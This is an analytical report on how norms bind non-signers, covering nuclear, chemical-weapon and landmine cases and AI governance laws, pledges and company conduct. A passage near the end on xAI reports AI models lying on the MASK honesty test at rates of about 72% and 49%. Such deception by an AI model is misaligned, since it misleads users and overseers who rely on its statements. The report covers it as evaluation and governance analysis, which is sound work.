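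For "Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations" (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz surveyed 1,127 American adults. Some read about a president who stayed out of a foreign war, and others about one who threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Disapproval of the second president was about 16 percentage points higher, although neither intervened.

Tingley and Tomz (2019) studied the Paris Agreement in *International commitments and domestic opinion*. Countries set their own emissions targets and face no penalty for missing them, so a target resembles a voluntary pledge more than a treaty limit. In late 2018 the researchers surveyed 2,230 American adults. Some imagined that the United States had joined and promised to cut its emissions by 25%, and others imagined that it had refused to join. All then chose between pairs of policies.

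| Choice | Support without a pledge | Support after a 25% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 25%, at $32 a month per household, rather than do nothing | 64% | 78% |
| Cut 25% rather than cut 10%, at $10 a month | 36% | 65% |
| Cut 10% rather than do nothing | 74% | 75% |

The pledge mattered most where people could have settled for a cheaper policy. It also raised Republicans' support for the 25% cut over doing nothing from 46% to 66%. In a follow-up with 1,574 people, its effect on that choice stayed at 14 or 15 points even when the cut cost households $128 a month. But a promise to cut only 10% reduced support for a 25% cut over a 10% cut to 28%, below its level with no promise, presumably because the promise made the smaller cut look sufficient.

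For *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 Americans to judge a government that had pledged to cut emissions by 25%. When it cut them by only 5%, 64% approved, but approval fell to 42% among those who also read that many countries had said the government should be ashamed. Foreign criticism made almost no difference to approval of a government that had kept its promise, or of one that had done nothing, which few people liked anyway. When the government apologized, criticism lowered approval by 8 points instead of 22. Telling the critics to mind their own business barely helped.

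These are reactions to short stories in which everyone learns about the breach, but real voters may never hear of it. The researchers also asked about the policy, and concede that the effect on approval of a particular politician might have been smaller. People with firm views may care little about the promise. Chaudoin found in *Promises or policies?* that Americans who already favoured or opposed free trade reacted only mildly when a leader broke a trade agreement, and that the strong reactions came from those without an opinion.

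### What if nobody promised anything?

The 64% who wanted a 25% cut without a pledge probably wanted lower emissions for their own reasons, and would have said the same if the Paris Agreement had never existed. Their support may therefore not show that voters will hold a non-signer to a norm. The experiment cannot separate the norm's influence from people's existing preferences, because everyone read a description of the agreement first. Measuring the norm's effect without a pledge would require another group that read nothing about the agreement.

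A 2020 survey in Japan asked about practices for which other countries criticise Japan, such as whaling and the rule that married couples must share a surname. Telling people that a practice was rare among rich countries did not measurably change their opinions. Telling them that it broke a treaty, and that their constitution requires Japan to observe its treaties, increased support for reform on whaling and surnames, though the surname result was not robust.

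The shaming study is only weak evidence about non-signers, because every respondent read about a government that had made a pledge. Critics of the government that kept its promise could complain only that it was doing too little, and its approval fell slightly, from 73% to 70%. But that government had also done much more than the others, so the criticism may have failed for that reason rather than because no promise had been broken.

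Voters therefore give an outsider a reason to keep a pledge it has made, even one with no legal force. There is little sign that they do the same for an outsider that has made no pledge. The American moratorium had stronger support, because presidents of both parties had publicly committed to it and because Congress and the laboratories could act without waiting for the public to notice.

### Staff, boards and investors in AI companies

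Employees can put pressure on an AI company, as voters can on a government, by quitting or speaking out. Some state and EU laws now protect those who report dangers, which should make speaking out less risky.

In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to announce in June that it would not renew the contract. The company also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. No treaty or pledge had required these steps. Google removed the weapons commitment in February 2025.

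A leak led OpenAI to change its exit agreements within days. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said that it would not enforce the agreements and began releasing former staff from them. The agreements affected safety because employees who fear losing their savings are unlikely to report a broken commitment.

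In both cases, the staff objected to something that outsiders could easily understand. Public cases in which staff pressure delayed a model are much harder to find. OpenAI's GPT-4o came out on schedule even though, as the Washington Post reported in July 2024, some staff were unhappy that the company had squeezed its safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date.

More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is a poor test of staff pressure on companies because the signatories addressed the government rather than their employers. Anthropic delayed a training run four months later, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter himself, so staff didn't need to persuade him.

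Staff can also push the other way. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which had no duty to maximise profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and investors lobbied for Altman's return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many were also about to sell shares at a price that the crisis threatened. The board had the legal power to overrule management but could not use it without the employees' support.

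Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the company's directors. There is no public record of the trust overruling management. Outside investors have even less reason to enforce a costly safety norm, since they bear part of the cost of delay while the benefit goes mostly to other people. At Google and Meta, the founders hold enough votes to defeat any shareholder resolution they oppose.

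Companies also have safety teams, their closest equivalent to the stewardship programme. But Congress funds the nuclear laboratories, and a law requires their directors to report every year, while a company's safety team gets its money from executives who want to release the model. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team had never received that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team when the team's leaders left.

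### When the leadership changes

Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that shifts in power from right to left weakened the effect of an IMF rule but did not remove it, which suggests that restraint does not depend only on who is in charge. The rule, which Simmons and von Stein had argued over, is a promise not to restrict everyday foreign payments. Grieco and his colleagues matched countries that had accepted it with similar ones that had not, and studied shifts to the left because left-wing governments tend to be keener on such restrictions.

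But their countries had all made a legal promise, and that promise may be what carried over to the new government. The record is mixed for states that never joined. The American moratorium on nuclear tests has lasted through six changes of party in the White House. American policy on landmines has been much less stable. The United States never signed the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but in 2014 President Obama adopted most of its rules everywhere except the Korean peninsula. Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022.

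One explanation is that some policies are easier to reverse than others. A president can change the landmine policy with a memorandum, and few people's jobs depend on it. Ending the test moratorium takes money, two or three years of preparation, and the cooperation of laboratories that have built their work around not testing. President Biden's order on reporting AI safety tests was easy to reverse, like the landmine policy, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A chief executive also announced Anthropic's six-week delay and its 14-day wait, and a successor could drop them in the same way.

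## Shared beliefs and stigma

Reputation, reciprocity and domestic politics all restrain an actor because breaking a norm would have bad consequences for it. Officials may also follow a norm because they believe it is right, or because they think a country like theirs does not do what the norm forbids. They may then reject the forbidden act without weighing the consequences. Constructivists, the political scientists who stress this motive, hold that shared ideas about proper conduct partly shape what states want.

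### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of a norm into three stages. The first is emergence, when campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs," try to persuade governments. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who helped found what became the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. If campaigners win over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted it. Some states matter more than others, so a weapons ban gains more from the support of a country that makes the weapon than from the support of one that has never owned it.

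In the second stage, the cascade, other governments adopt the norm quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers, or think well of themselves. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Professional training helps by teaching the norm to new recruits, whose predecessors had to be persuaded of it.

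Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a good theory of why norms reach a tipping point, and many norms never do. Their second stage also overlaps with reputation, because a government that adopts a norm to look legitimate cares what others think of it. Shared belief is easiest to tell apart from reputation in the third stage.

### Telling belief from reputation

The inequality used earlier for reputation can include belief. Suppose that a breach also costs the actor *s*, the shame its leaders would feel even if nobody found out. The actor then complies when

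*c* < *p* × *L* + *s*

The non-signer in the worked case faced a compliance cost of 10 and an expected loss of 6, so it broke the rule. It would comply if *s* were above 4. If it could act in complete secrecy, *p* would be zero, and it would comply only if *s* were above 10. Reputation cannot restrain an actor that is sure of not being caught, but belief can. (The inequality still treats belief as a price. Once officials have fully internalised a norm, they no longer do the sum.)

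The best evidence that states or firms follow a norm out of belief is restraint that outsiders would not have noticed, or a record of what officials said in private. If officials rejected an option because allies or voters would object, their motive was reputation or domestic politics. If they called it wrong, or never raised it although it would have been useful, belief is more likely. It also helps to know whether the restraint lasted when breaking the norm became more rewarding.

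Public excuses are weak evidence of both belief in a norm and adherence to it. The United States kept its landmines in Korea even though, as Finnemore and Sikkink point out, it felt it had to explain why it still needed them.

### The nuclear taboo

No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans their use, yet none has used one in war since 1945. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes part of this record to a taboo, a strong prohibition on something that people regard as dangerous to the whole community. She defines the nuclear taboo as the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, and keeps it separate from the record of non-use because the explanation would otherwise be circular.

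American leaders did not at first share the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In 1956 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, expected the whole world to accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. For years the United States opposed efforts to ban their use because it relied on them for its security. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the taboo to an international protest movement, the UN and states without nuclear weapons. This suggests that weaker actors can create a norm that the strongest do not want.

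Deterrence, the obvious rival to stigma as an explanation for nuclear restraint, fits the early years poorly. For about a decade after 1945 the United States had little nuclear retaliation to fear, yet it did not use the bomb in Korea or during the crises over Berlin and Dien Bien Phu. In 1991 it effectively ruled out nuclear use against Iraq, which had no such weapons. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, concede that other factors also contributed at various times, including a shortage of bombs, doubts about their military value, the views of allies, and luck. They argue that the doubts about military value were partly moral, since officials increasingly saw the weapons as out of proportion to any likely aim. They may be right, but this makes the stigma explanation hard to test, because any practical objection could count as a disguised moral one.

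Survey evidence is mixed on how deep the stigma against certain weapons goes. *Atomic Aversion* describes an experiment in which Americans chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist target. Fewer than a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. They seem to have been weighing results more than following a taboo. *Too Brutal for War* compared six kinds of weapon, varying the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. The type of weapon strongly affected support in its own right, as one would expect if some weapons carry a stigma. Neither study tested officials, who have had more time to think about the subject than survey respondents.

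### Poison gas in the Second World War

The United States signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war, but a lobby that included the army's own Chemical Warfare Service kept the Senate from voting on it. The country did not ratify until 1975, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*. President Roosevelt nevertheless promised in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first. It kept that promise. (By NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the ban on first use had become customary law by 1943, which would have bound the United States anyway. General Joseph Stilwell evidently disagreed, writing in 1945 that "We are not bound in any way not to use it".)

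Military unreadiness explains why Germany did not use chemical weapons in World War II better than it explains why the United States did not. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro 2000) explains that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready to deliver when the war began, and that raw materials later ran short. The U.S. Chemical Warfare Service received a billion dollars in 1942 and employed more than 60,000 people. By mid-1945 the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, and Japan only 7,500.

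Fear of retaliation explains well why the United States did not use poison gas before May 1945. The historian Barton Bernstein's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) describes how the head of the Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas in the Pacific in December 1943, after heavy losses at Tarawa. The army refused because Germany might then use gas against the coming landings in France. Early in 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas on Okinawa, and he later said that British fears of German retaliation were the main obstacle.

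Germany's surrender on 8 May removed that obstacle three months before the war ended. Price and Tannenwald go too far in saying that Japan posed no threat of retaliation, since American planners expected it to make limited gas attacks on civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. Marshall again proposed using gas, and General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason to wait. In the inequality, *L* had fallen sharply and the gain from a breach had risen.

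The proposal still failed. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out first use. Leahy had earlier told Roosevelt in private that gas and germ warfare "would violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". The navy and air force preferred bombing and blockade for practical reasons. Apparently nobody took the plan to President Truman, and Japan surrendered before the planned invasion, when the pressure to use gas would have been greatest.

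Marshall's views show that the norm was far from internalised. He argued that gas was no less humane than flamethrowers and would save American lives. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) treats him as a case of two norms in conflict. A commander who also feels bound to protect his soldiers can come to see using a forbidden weapon as a painful choice, which greatly weakens the taboo. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, was even less troubled. In 1944 he compared moral objections to gas to changing fashions in women's skirts, and he gave up the idea of using it only when his advisers told him it would not be worthwhile.

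Even so, army planners thought that using gas would require a decision at the highest level, consultation with the Allies and a campaign to educate the public. The air force had burned Tokyo in March 1945 without any of this. Stigma probably raised the threshold for using gas, although most of the people who refused to use it had practical reasons too. Price and Tannenwald add that stigma helped lead governments to single out gas for deterrence, when they could have issued the same warnings about firebombing. Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter*, doubts that the strength of a norm explains much by itself. He compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, and found that the habits and doctrines of each country's armed forces predicted restraint better.

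### The landmine ban

Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on them or trips a wire, often years after the fighting ends. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 60 governments, about a third of all states, supported a ban by May 1997. More than 120 signed the treaty that December, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Petrova argues that new norms can spread partly because great powers oppose them, if campaigners and leading smaller states organise the effort.

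The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change the conduct of great powers that reject it, because other states and campaigners judge them by its standard and the powers start to adjust their behavior and explain themselves in response. His main example is American policy.

| Activity | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| Use | Used mines widely in the 1991 Gulf War; from then until 2024, one known use, in Afghanistan in 2002 |
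| Export | Congress halted exports in October 1992; President Biden approved a transfer to Ukraine in November 2024 |
| Production | Made its last mines in 1997; President Obama renounced further production in June 2014 |

Much of this restraint came before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it. The export ban was one of the campaign's first successes, and other governments copied it. The end of large-scale use also has a military explanation. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that some commanders in the Gulf War had been reluctant to use mines because the mines slowed American troops and could injure them.

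Later evidence fits Bower's account better. In 1998 President Clinton set a goal of joining the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon could find alternatives. President George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004 but promised to give up mines that do not disable themselves. In 2003 the United States moved about 90,000 antipersonnel mines to the Gulf region before invading Iraq and used none. It also used none while Trump's looser rules applied, though it had few occasions to do so. The United States evidently considered using the mines it shipped to the Gulf, so officers had not come to regard them as unthinkable. They may have judged that mines were not worth the trouble, partly because of the treaty.

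The war in Ukraine raised the value of mines. Russia, another non-signer, has laid them in large numbers since 2022. In November 2024 Biden agreed to send American mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty, although his policy ruled out such transfers. Officials stressed that the mines would disable themselves within weeks and that Ukraine had promised not to use them in populated areas. In December 2025 the Washington Post reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered an end to Biden's limits and a new policy that would let commanders use mines outside Korea.

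Some members also decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving in March 2025, citing the greater threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. Finland announced two weeks later that it planned to leave too. A withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw in the middle of a war. It instead declared its membership suspended, which the treaty does not provide for.

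If these governments had regarded mines as simply wrong, a stronger Russia would have made the ban harder to keep, but they would not have debated whether to keep it. They reversed themselves within months, so the norm had probably never passed the second stage for them. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, fifteen years after the treaty opened. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Its government argued that abandoning the ban would weaken the stigma and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines.

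The five also left by the legal route and said they would still protect civilians, and about 160 states remain members. This is some evidence for the strength of the law, but it gives little support to Bower's argument, which concerns states outside the treaty. For those states, the reversals suggest that a treaty can make a weapon embarrassing to use when it has little value, but that the embarrassment matters less when the weapon becomes useful.

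### Limited early release of AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. The research group Epoch AI, in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. No pledge required this form of release. The Seoul commitments oblige companies to hold back a model whose risks they cannot reduce enough, but they do not mention giving defenders a head start.

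OpenAI had already tried limited release in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. It released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If a norm had formed in 2019, companies in 2026 would probably have treated limited release of dangerous models as routine.

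OpenAI came closest to following Anthropic, though its own programme began earlier. In February 2026 it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave vetted security professionals fewer restrictions on hacking-related requests. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it offered them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of a model already on general sale. OpenAI said it wanted defensive tools to reach as many legitimate users as possible. It restricted only the more permissive version, whereas Anthropic held back its whole model. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, so that case is poor evidence of a shared belief.

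The other companies add little support. Google joined Project Glasswing, but using a rival's restricted model does not commit it to restricting its own. Meta put its Muse Spark model into its public chatbot the day after Anthropic's announcement. It had judged that the model could not carry out serious attacks by itself, so a norm about dangerous models would not have applied. Leading Chinese laboratories, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, usually publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. They present this as openness and a way to spread the technology. Publishing the weights also rules out a head start for defenders, because nobody can recall a published model. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using cheap open models, according to CyberScoop.

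Anthropic's own restriction was brief. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was also publicly available, although OpenAI rated its hacking risk at the company's highest level. With its safeguards off, Astra broke into the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built. Both companies now put safeguards on a dangerous model before selling it widely, and may give defenders early access.

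In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, limited release is an emerging norm at most. Anthropic is trying to persuade others to adopt it, and OpenAI has a similar practice. Open-weight developers have not adopted it, though their support matters most, just as a ban on landmines most needs the support of mine producers. The two companies' motives are also hard to separate, because a limited release protects people from hackers but also saves computing power when a model is expensive to run, lowers the risk of a scandal, and may head off regulation.

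A better test of belief is whether a company holds back when a rival is selling something as capable. In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market, so the pause could lose Anthropic customers while doing less to keep strong hacking tools from attackers. The pause is harder to explain by cost alone than the April restriction, though Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public and had reasons to look careful.

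## Laws and sanctions that reach non-members

A government or company that does not believe in a norm, and has no rival or voter to fear, may still pay for ignoring it. Other governments can restrict trade with it, write the norm into a law that binds it anyway, hold it to its own public statements, or simply lean on it. None of this needs its signature. (An actor that such a law binds is no longer an outsider to the law, but it remains one to the treaty or pledge that the law copies.)

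### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosols and the cleaning of electronics. If only some countries joined, factories could move to the others and sell their products back. Article 4 of the protocol was meant to prevent this by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but dropped the idea in 1993 because inspectors would often have found no trace of the chemicals.

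Under an exemption in paragraph 8 of Article 4, members may keep trading with a non-member if their meeting finds it "in full compliance" with the treaty's limits and it has submitted data showing this. The non-member must also comply with Article 4 itself, so it has to restrict its own trade with other non-members.

Article 4's exemption put the burden of proof on the non-member, which faced trade limits unless it showed that it was complying. It therefore gained nothing by hiding a breach, whereas in the reputation argument an actor that breaks a rule suffers only if somebody notices. Suppose the trade limits would impose a loss of 5 on the non-signer in the earlier worked case. Its expected loss from a breach rises from 6 to 11, which is more than the 10 that compliance costs, so it complies.

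For a developing country that used few of these chemicals, joining was usually a better bargain than the exemption:

| Choice | Trade in CFCs with members | Limits on its own use | Money from the treaty's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | Yes | Start ten years later | Yes |
| Stay out and prove full compliance | Yes, if the members agree | Same as for rich countries | No |
| Stay out and do not comply | No | None | No |

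By 1997 the Montreal Protocol had 163 members and only 24 states remained outside it, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Those 24 had about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or user of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls.

South Korea's decision to join is the best evidence that the trade limits mattered. Its domestic CFC production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the switch to other chemicals to cost much more than the fund would pay. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. A year later, members dropped the idea of banning goods made with CFCs, so part of the threat worked without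 being carried out. Even after joining, Korea consumed 15% more in 1994 than it had in 1986.

Money also mattered. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the members agreed in 1990 to create the fund, and India and China had made clear they would stay out without it. The first import bans took effect the same year, so the timing doesn't show whether countries joined because of the threat or the money, and the OECD considers it impossible to say how much each contributed. The OECD plausibly explains that the fund brought in India and China, and that nearly every other country had more reason to join as the market outside the treaty shrank.

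UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* (1992) allowed non-members to claim the exemption provisionally if they declared full compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993. Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey did so, and UNEP's *Decision V/3* extended their exemption on condition that they sent new data for 1993. All four were ratifying a 1990 amendment that added more chemicals to the treaty, which treats a state as a non-member for those chemicals until it accepts the amendment. For them the exemption covered the period before they finished ratifying. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that by the end of 1995 the committee responsible had reviewed data from 22 states and accepted 13.

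Taiwan is closer to a permanent outsider, because it is not a UN member and could not join the Montreal Protocol. *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2024) describes how it followed the rich countries' timetable anyway, ending its consumption of halons (chemicals used to fight fires) in 1994 and of CFCs in 1996. The dates match the treaty's and one Taiwanese regulation has the treaty's name in its title, so Taiwan was following the treaty deliberately. Its reasons are less clear. In an official note headed *Montreal Protocol* (1993), a British official argued that Article 4, which refers to a "State not party", did not cover Taiwan, and Britain was asking other European governments to agree. If they did, Taiwan faced a weaker threat than Korea had, but it depended on exports and could hardly rely on every government reading the article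 that way.

### Writing the safety framework into law

The AI texts that companies have signed do not restrict trade with those that refuse. But California and New York have taken the main promise in the Seoul commitments, that a company will publish a safety framework and follow it, and made it a legal duty. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It works as follows:

1. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.
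2. Each must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and review it at least once a year (Morrison Foerster (2025)). The framework has to explain how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and how it would reduce the risk.
3. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part.
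4. It must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.
5. It must comply with its own framework. If it does not, or if it makes a statement that the law forbids, it faces a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation (Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*).

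New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act requires the same kind of framework as SB 53, but companies must report incidents sooner, within 72 hours (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

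Both laws apply equally to companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they leave the contents of the framework largely to the company. Brittney Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, criticises this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher points out that Anthropic had a detailed policy with specific triggers but, just before SB 53 took effect, published a separate and much thinner document to satisfy the law. Anthropic can therefore depart from the detailed policy without breaking the requirement to follow its framework.

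The penalty is also small. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, a rate at which it would earn $1 million in less than half an hour. The fine alone would not make a company comply if a delay would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. The company might still comply to protect its reputation, since a court would establish the facts in a public lawsuit.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, sees the lack of detail as a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards into law. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical standards but objects to the companies writing them. Financial auditing offers a middle way, in which a private expert body writes the accounting rules under a government regulator's oversight, but no such body exists for frontier AI.

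### Liability for public statements

SB 53's penalty for misleading statements extends an older rule. In many countries, a company breaks the law if it deceives its customers, even about a promise it made voluntarily. The US Federal Trade Commission has used its power over deceptive practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled one such case in 2012, after the agency accused it of making public some information it had told users they could keep private. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

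This liability can backfire, as it did with Nike. In the 1990s the company defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories in letters and press releases. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued it for false advertising, and in 2002 California's supreme court ruled that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has less free-speech protection. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. It also did not publicly release its next corporate responsibility report.

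Liability for breaking a public promise applies to signers and to non-signers that publish their own policies, but not to companies that promise nothing. This makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. Anthropic's document for California, which gives little detail, fits that pattern. However, its detailed policy is still a public statement, and Anthropic could face a deception case if it falsely claimed to be following that policy.

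### The EU code and the companies that refused it

In the European Union, the law came before the voluntary code. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and following the Code of Practice is one way to meet them. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

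Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it, which involves less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signers could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025), and none of them was Chinese.

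A company that refuses to sign the EU's Code of Practice still has to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If it makes one of the most advanced models, it must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can show that it complies by other appropriate methods, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine for one violation in California.

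Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Meta was not rejecting safety norms in general, since it had already published a safety framework, as it had promised at Seoul. It also later signed the White House accord, so it seems more willing to sign texts with no law behind them, which would make sense if it mainly dislikes legal exposure. But it may also have signed the accord to stay on good terms with its own government.

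xAI signed the safety chapter and dismissed the rest as "overreach", as TechInformed reported. It must therefore show that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". It has resisted similar duties in the United States, where it sued in December 2025 to block a California law that makes developers describe their training data.

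xAI's conduct on safety, the part it did sign, was no more reassuring. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they do not believe. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. That may mean xAI was by then taking the limit seriously, or it may be luck. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's enforcement powers had taken effect when xAI released the coding model, so it faced no penalty under either.

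### Early government access in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order on frontier AI. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on their hacking abilities. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

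Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, against Anthropic. It barred all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply (HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026)). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. One official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release (Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*).

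The government's reasons for acting are disputed. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that a narrow weakness did not justify withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Others blamed Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company, or its quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models (Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*).

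The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* complains that the two sides negotiated this in private, so other companies learned little about what would be expected of them.

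Other companies seem to have understood that they should cooperate too. On the day the government eased the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it instead of the open launch OpenAI had planned. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. In late June the White House also urged Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

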